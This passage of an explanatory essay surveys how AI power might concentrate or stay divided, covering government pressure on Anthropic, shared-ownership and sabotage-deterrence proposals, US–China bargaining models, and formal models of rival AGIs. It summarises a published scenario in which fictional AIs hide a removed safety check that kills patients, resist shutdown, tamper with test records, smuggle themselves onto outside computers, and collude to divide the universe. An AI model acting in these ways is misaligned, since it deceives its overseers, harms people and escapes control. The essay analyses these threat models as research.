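In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute shows that a government can seriously harm a leading AI company long before the courts decide whether its actions are legal. It is weaker evidence that a government would stop a company from becoming too powerful. The Pentagon wanted more access to Anthropic's AI and punished the company for limiting how the military could use it. Anthropic kept control of its models, and in November it released the one that Artificial Analysis ranks first. The case was still in court eight months after the designation, which is longer than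 the six-month lead in Davidson's preferred version.

The case also complicates the idea that state control makes a takeover less likely. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A president planning a coup could punish a company for refusing to help, using the same power that would let a responsible president restrain a dangerous company.

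Partial public ownership would be another form of intervention. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 percent public share of AI firms, but that there was no legal mechanism for it.

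OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate 1 to 5 percent of its shares to a fund that would distribute AI profits to citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, 5 percent would be worth $42.5 billion. A stake that size would give the public some of the money but very little control, whereas a 50 percent stake might let the government choose the company's directors. Some commentators want full nationalization. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not own it.

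Congress has moved much more slowly than the Pentagon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

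Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

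A rule about releases would not by itself restrain a company that used its best AI only internally, to design robots or run its own businesses. Evaluators inside the company could notice such use much earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But safety auditors may not check whether a company is gaining too much power with an AI that works exactly as intended.

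Forethought's argument that a state could restrain a company assumes that the state can see what the company is doing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others disputed this in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what these models could do. The signatories were campaigning for stricter laws, so they had reason to stress how little lawmakers knew. But if they are even partly right, a government might learn about a decisive lead only after the company had begun to use it.

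The companies also influence the rules that would restrain them. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Davidson expects an aspiring monopolist to lobby for favourable rules, among other methods, but companies with no such ambition also do this.

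### Sharing the ownership of an AGI company

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which AGI stays in the hands of one or more private companies and people and governments everywhere can buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company or impose special taxes on it. The company could spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom thinks the situation in 2025 was already fairly close to this model, since investors in many countries could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the main chip suppliers.

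The model relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any new international agency would be. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose a government confiscating the company, because they would lose money. Foreign governments could share in the profits and vote on how the company developed AI, which might make them less inclined to race against or sabotage it.

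Bostrom also argues that a company-run project would be fairer than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient for global share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project that belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, it would be about 0.96. However, the estimate for share ownership covers shares in general, and ownership of a single AGI company could be much more concentrated.

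Votes could be even more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have ten, and class C shares have 1,000. If 99 percent of the shares were class A and 1 percent class C, the class C owners would get 1 percent of the profits but 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed, but he suggests founders might receive some class C shares.

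Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. With several, competition would limit the power of each. For the single-company option, he suggests that governments might subsidise the company, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust action. That would give the company the monopoly that Davidson treats as the difficult first step towards outgrowing the world.

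The promise not to seize the company creates another problem, because the threat of seizure is one of Forethought's main reasons for thinking a company would not take over. A government that could not break its promise would have to trust the company to obey the law even after the company became extremely powerful. If the government could break the promise, investors would have much less protection. Bostrom mentions a possible compromise that would let several parties, acting together, remotely disable the company's most important AI hardware. This could restrain both the company and its host government, unless the company's AI found a way around it.

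Foreign shareholders would also worry that the United States could still stop the company from selling them its best AI. Bostrom expects that countries able to compete, such as China, might therefore continue their own AGI projects even if they owned a large part of the American company and trusted Washington to respect their shares.

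## Two rival states with nearly equal AI

A state slightly behind in AI can still act against the leader, because it has capable AI of its own, spies and a modern military. If it expects to lose its independence once the leader has superintelligence, it has reason to use them before then. The United States and China are the obvious example, since their best released models are only months apart.

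Waiting may be more dangerous for the state that is behind in AI than it was for either side in the Cold War. As long as both nuclear powers could retaliate, a government that held its fire could expect to survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which the leader dominates the follower if it keeps control of its AI, and both suffer a disaster if it doesn't. A follower that accepts this reasoning might prefer the risks of interfering with the leader's project to the risks of doing nothing.

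A follower has less reason to start a fight if it is confident the gap will stay small, because it can then expect to reach superintelligence soon after the leader, or even before it. But as AI progress speeds up, a six-month lead can become a much larger difference in capability. The follower is therefore probably most tempted to interfere when it sees the leader starting to pull away.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

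In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this temptation could keep the peace. If each state could wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, neither could expect to complete a bid for domination. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. Hendrycks and Khoja later answered the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

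The process starts with detection. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology programmes, and most AI laboratories have weak security. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Agencies would look above all for fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation with little human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this could give one state superintelligence before anyone else could respond, or leave nobody in control.

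A state that detected such a project would object, say what it would do if the work continued, and then escalate in stages. It might begin by covertly sabotaging training runs. If that failed, it could move to more damaging cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on the data centres. Starting with the mildest measures would give the leader a chance to back down. The proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

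If the threat worked, the leader would give up the most dangerous methods and no sabotage would be necessary. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not centre on retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state practising MAIM stops the rival's project from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the prospect of losing the project could deter the leader even if it would not know who had sabotaged it.

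Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to last only some years. They hope states will use the time to set up inspections and then treaties, because few governments would agree to halt AI development without a way to catch and stop cheats. MAIM could preserve a balance of power during those years, but a lasting balance would depend on these agreements.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this will remain possible. Developers might spread training across many sites or build hidden data centres. Even if a rival could count every chip, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting AI was.

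Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into rivals' work would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. But the threat of sabotage gives a leader a reason to hide its work, so they want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to seek dominance. Few military planners would recommend this, because a leader would have to leave its most valuable technology somewhat exposed.

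Another difficulty is deciding when to act. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a leader could take many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

Fully autonomous research is the proposal's clearest red line, but it would be hard to apply. In Anthropic's August estimate, AI led 26 percent of the company's research but did none of the measured tasks with full autonomy, so on a strict reading Anthropic had not crossed the line. A Chinese analyst who waited for full autonomy might have very little time left to respond, while one who reacted at 26 percent would be treating ordinary commercial software development as a threat to China's survival.

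Analysts also disagree about how much time would remain. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if progress turned out to be faster. They also say that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. For example, American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

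### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson from the same American policy. A Chinese cyberattack to sabotage an American AI project would risk nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. If fear of American retaliation protects the power grid, it could also protect data centres. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

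Public attitudes also favour the leader. Most people regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They see a state that sabotages a rival's bid for total dominance as defending itself against an aggressor.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a different objection. If a state would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or was sabotaged, it might as well continue. Let *V* be the value of completing superintelligence, *K* the extra loss from having the project wrecked instead of stopping voluntarily, and *q* the probability that sabotage succeeds. The threat deters the leader only if *qK* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*. If superintelligence is worth ten times the extra loss, sabotage must have at least a 91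 percent chance of success. If there is no extra loss, any chance of completing the project justifies continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods that were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but a leader that could repair damage faster than its rivals could inflict it would still finish its project.

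The United States could also reject the whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it fortifies and hides its AI projects and commits to massive retaliation for any attack on them. This would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also leave an American victory possible, whereas MAIM would tend to preserve the present balance of power.

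A follower might prefer to steal the leader's AI. Wildeford and Delaney believe that China could very likely steal an American model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, if it wanted to. A reply posted under their article treats theft as a form of sabotage because it shrinks the gap between the two states. Theft is less likely than a missile strike to start a war. However, theft would leave two states with dangerous AI instead of none, so it would reduce the risk of domination but not the risk of an accident.

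*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, finds in a formal model that the United States and China would both choose sabotage. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

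### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind the race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.

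On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might choose a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not escalate to all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without the risk of such an attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that states are informed. The United States might keep the project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose.

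The winner would also risk losing control of its own AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so only a sudden leap would give the leader a decisive advantage. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. If the builders lost control, they would face a system that, by assumption, could defeat a superpower's armed forces.

A government that kept control of its AI would still hold extraordinary power over its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to protect, especially if officials had built the system quickly and in secret.

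They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each state should race whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the dangers of winning reduce the value of racing alone to 2, the states face a trust dilemma, and each should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could raise a state's confidence above that level.

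The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but a government could reject part of it if it thinks its engineers would keep control or China would not dare to attack. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. In 2026 the companies building the strongest models also sell AI to the public and use it for their own research, so inspectors might struggle to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product.

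### A model with four strategic worlds

The result in the example above depends on its numbers, and a more detailed model helps to show where such numbers might come from. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated when pausing would serve each state's own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing to improve safety. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. That figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10 percent or more.

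Four other quantities affect the choice:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is zero if the two states are equal and grows with the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, measures how far luck can outweigh capability.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. The model measures it relative to a safe win, which has a value of 1.

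If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). Equal states each have a 50 percent chance. With *σ* at 0.1, a state's chance falls to 18 percent if it pauses while an equal rival races.

A state compares that danger with the cost of catastrophe. If the frontrunner is pausing, the laggard also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*))*P* − 1.

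The frontrunner's condition is the same, with 1 − *P* in place of *P*. Two similar conditions determine whether a state would pause even if its rival raced. Together, the conditions produce four worlds. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

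Based on these conditions, the table shows which values of *C* lead to each world in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance if both choose the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (*Δ* = 0) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (*Δ* = 0.1) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (*Δ* = 0.2) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

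The range in which the outcome depends on trust is by far the widest when the two states are equal, and it disappears when the gap between them is large. The leading state then has enough of a lead to pause, but the trailing state gains so little from a safe race that it may risk a dangerous one. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when the states are evenly matched. In their equations, though, racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range of costs when one state has a moderate lead than when the two are equal.

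A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain one once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because a state that cuts corners is then less confident of winning.

A higher risk of losing control gives both states more reason to pause together, but it also leaves a state that pauses alone worse off, because the model assumes that taking more risk brings more speed. If the risk from racing doubles to 30 percent, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.6. But a state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were above 21, up from 8.9.

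In this model, a pause makes the race slower and safer, but one state still wins, and if *W* is 1 the other ends up with nothing. Safe Harmony therefore prevents a catastrophe but not domination. Two powers would remain only if the winner's advantage were small or the winner agreed to share. The model also ends when the first state builds superintelligence, although in reality the loser might continue its own dangerous project.

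Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite warnings from prominent researchers, a 2023 declaration by 28 countries, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. However, the model depends on what the two governments believe, and this evidence gives little indication of what Chinese leaders think.

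### Whether the two countries are racing

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: the United States might lose, the rivalry might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI. A common argument for racing is that a leader can use part of its lead to slow down and work on safety. If the two states are nearly equal, there is hardly any lead to use, and each has a reason to loosen its safeguards whenever it fears the other is about to pass it.

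War could also begin by mistake. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure the military value of an AI system. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its computers, and both might expect to win. Taiwan, which China claims, also produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race would add to an existing danger of war.

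Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that either country would launch a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may not believe that an attack would end the rival's programme. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an apparently harmless research project. Restraint would be less certain if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

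China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first, and they say secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed the sale of some powerful Nvidia chips to China. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret projects, and China might start racing if it believed the United States already was.

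Sharing safety research is one of the more practical proposals. Neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains if the other learns how to prevent it. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such cooperation would make accidents less likely, but would not settle which country held more power afterwards.

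### Dividing the future in advance

Two evenly matched states could also agree on what happens if one of them wins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China promise, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a state would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources available after superintelligence than a 20 percent chance of controlling them all.

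This depends on how much the state values additional resources. If value is linear, so that twice the resources are twice as good, both options are worth 0.20. But the first fifth of the future's resources could make a country safe and extremely rich, and the rest might matter less. If value grows with the square root of the share, the guaranteed fifth is worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.20. A ruler who cared mainly about being supreme might prefer the gamble.

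If each state values a share at its square root, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, because √0.04 is 0.20. The leader, with an 80 percent chance, would accept anything above 64 percent. These minimums add up to 68 percent, so the states can divide the remaining 32 percent so that both do better than they would by racing.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Left to bargain over |
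|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The states have to make the deal early because they have less room to bargain as the winner becomes clearer. Once one side is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to give anything away. The follower should therefore want to settle while the race is still open, and so should the leader if it is unsure it will stay ahead.

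Overconfidence could prevent a deal even between equals. If each government believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 percent, and no division can satisfy both. Sharing information about their AI programmes might correct this overconfidence, but it could also help the follower catch up or either side plan an attack.

Risk of disaster makes an agreement more attractive, even for states with linear values. Suppose a race has a 15 percent chance of destroying everything of value to both sides. A state that would win 20 percent of the races that avoid disaster has a 17 percent chance of a good outcome, and its rival has a 68 percent chance. A deal that avoided the disaster would give the two states another 15 percent of the future to bargain over.

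The harder problem is making the winner keep its promise. A state with superintelligence might be able to disarm or ignore the loser, and no court could force it to hand over 20 percent of its resources. Its future leaders might also reject what their predecessors signed. A state that expects to lose can foresee this, so it may prefer to keep racing or to sabotage the leader while it still can.

AI might eventually help rival states make and keep agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two states could use it to enforce a treaty, possibly forever and even if both came to regret it. AI negotiators could examine each side's secrets, work out a deal and then erase their memory of everything except the terms. But each state would have to trust the system that enforced the treaty, and the technology might arrive only when one side was already about to win.

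Until then, the winner's promise would be more believable if the loser received something valuable in advance. The states might share advanced chips or copies of their models, or each might hold a switch that could disable the other's most important data centres. A loser that kept its nuclear deterrent could still defend its territory, but claiming a fifth of the winner's economy would be much harder. The threat of sabotage could enforce the deal during development, but only until the winner could protect its AI. A joint project would avoid the handover, if the two governments trusted each other enough to build one.

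### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but their public commitments fell far short of a deal of this kind. In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

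In official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are specifically about machines that outperform people. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still referred to AI.

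The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped its operators and attacked computers in the other country, because the government responsible could explain that the attack was an accident. It would be less useful for secret sabotage, which the attacker would have reason to deny. The quoted statements set no limit on AI development and do not mention inspections or sharing future gains.

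Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

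## Many superhuman AIs owned by competing companies

A company can own a superhuman AI without controlling it. If several companies build them at about the same time, the AIs could become the competitors, some following their developers' instructions and others pursuing their own goals. The number of powers left would then depend on whether the AIs fight, restrain one another or form alliances.

### A contest among four AI companies

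The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a contest month by month. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, earlier published *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, dominates the race. The main changes in the new scenario are that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that its best AI resists being shut down. A Chinese company, DeepCent, starts more than six months behind but catches up by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

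| AI | Developer | Whose goals it serves | Share of space in the final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain | Its own | 25% |
| Deep-2 | DeepCent | Its own | 50% |
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs | Its developers', later the US government's | 25% |

The story begins in January 2027. Competition for customers pushes the companies to release their AIs early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update its medication software, and the AI removes a safety check to make the software faster. It knows this could cause overdoses but doesn't tell the engineers, and four patients die. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power devoted to safety. Elaris uses the resulting research to build Elara-3, which is honest with its developers.

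In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly works against its makers. Agent-4 expects its makers to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent tells its own AI, Deep-1, to study the copy. Deep-1 also has goals that its makers did not intend, and the two AIs secretly form a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies. They need each other, so neither has a reason to betray the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes the much more capable Deep-2.

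A whistleblower then leaks OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the White House orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the president shuts it down anyway. DeepCent then decides to freeze its own copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 smuggles itself onto computers around the world before they are all shut down. It publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept. The United States moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

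In December Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a world war, because they put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent and most of that depended on humans fighting one another. When the United States retaliates only against Iran, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 is the stronger side, but it accepts because it wants to avoid mass deaths and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything.

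The three AIs enforce the deal by designing a fourth, Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips. Most governments believe it only enforces an arms control treaty. Elara-3 later helps overthrow authoritarian governments, including China's, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States. The three AIs keep their separate goals and property, but none of them can challenge Consensus-1, so the outcome is very close to Bostrom's singleton.

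### What the scenario depends on

The scenario's most important step is Elaris building an AI that its developers can trust. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds such an AI, but also that at least one fails to.

Early releases also matter because they alert the public. Job losses and the hospital deaths prepare voters and officials to act when the evidence against Agent-4 leaks. One reader objected that people would forget four deaths within days and guessed it would take about 10,000 to change policy.

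The ending also requires the AIs to make promises they cannot break. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one where it protected many countries' interests, but both ran into problems. The author does not know whether these problems reflect something about the world or just a lack of imagination.

The AI Futures Project gives no probability for the whole scenario. The author thinks its events are the most likely course given the starting assumptions, and says that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland find them at least plausible. The exception is the final deal, which the author thinks could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war. The author chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo called the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, but added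 that similar events often occur in the simulation exercises his group runs.

### When the first AI would attack

In the AI Futures scenario, nobody eliminates a rival AI by force. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses a series of models to examine when an AI would do so. The simplest model has two AGIs that both seek power. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to complete a defence before the attack.

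Let *A* be the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* the second AGI's lag behind the first. The attack succeeds, leaving only one AGI, if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AGI is 15 days behind the first. The second AGI's defence is ready on day 18, so both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AGI can't defend itself in time. In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack that takes days to prepare might put the chance of a single survivor at 92 percent or more.

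Bostrom thought that a takeoff that started slowly and then accelerated would help the leader. This acceleration makes no difference in this model, because both AGIs go through the same takeoff and only the delay between them matters. But a leader that had improved enormously while its rival was still weak could probably prepare an attack faster, which would reduce *A*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if success depended on relative strength.

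In their next model, the leader chooses whether to attack. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *N* the value of leaving its rival alone, and *F* the value of attacking and failing. The leader should attack if its chance of success is greater than (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*). If *V* is 100, *N* is 50 and *F* is 40, a 17 percent chance is enough. If retaliation or lost trade lowers *F* to −100, the leader needs a 75 percent chance.

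The second AGI could also attack, but it would succeed only if *L* + *A* were less than *D*. Choosing to attack would also leave it with no defence ready if the leader struck first, so it will usually defend itself instead. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has the same reason for caution, so secrecy about capabilities could help to keep the peace. Such secrecy conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires rivals to know roughly how advanced each other's AI is.

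More competitors also make an attack less attractive, because an aspiring sole ruler must defeat all of them. If it had an independent 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 59 percent of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. The attacker's odds would be better if all five used the same software, since one flaw might expose them all.

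Whether several AGIs survive depends heavily on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In computer security, attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because they need to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. The advantage may shift to the defender when both spend a lot, because the defender can then find and repair nearly every flaw. AI that repairs software automatically could therefore make it more likely that several AGIs survive.

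All of these models rule out a negotiated peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the weaker AGI gains nothing by conceding, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. In the AI Futures scenario, the AIs solve this problem by building Consensus-1. The models also treat the conflict as a single round in which a completed defence works forever. But an AGI that survived the first attack would have to defend against every later one, so the models are more useful for understanding how a multipolar world might begin than how long it would last.

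### Why several AIs might be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly. The friendly AGIs could defend human interests, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

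The argument works only if the friendly AIs can restrain the others. If each of ten AIs independently had a 10 percent chance of being friendly, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one was friendly, but at least one would almost certainly not be. Even if each had a 90 percent chance, all ten would be friendly only 35 percent of the time. If a single hostile AI could do irreparable harm, for example by releasing an unstoppable disease, every additional AI would increase the danger. The odds are also unlikely to be independent, because competing companies often use similar training methods and could all make the same mistake.

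The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about containment. In his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he points out that an AI can be stronger than any other AI but weaker than all the others combined. If most AIs were well aligned, they would have strong reasons to unite against one that was not. Their values would only need to overlap enough on how to treat people.

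A rogue AI would have some advantages over that coalition. It could break laws and act without permission, while an aligned AI might have to wait for human approval. In the AI Futures scenario, Agent-4 helps criminals so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime, something Elara-3 would not do. But aligned AIs can tell the truth about themselves and are more likely to have human help. Elara-3 overtakes its rivals because the US government gives its developer most of OpenBrain's computing power.

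Supporters of a multipolar outcome also argue that it would give engineers more than one attempt at alignment. If the first superhuman AI had a dangerous flaw but could not take over, engineers could study it and build a better one. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align today's language models, because they had never seen one. Later researchers developed workable methods by learning from their mistakes with weaker systems.

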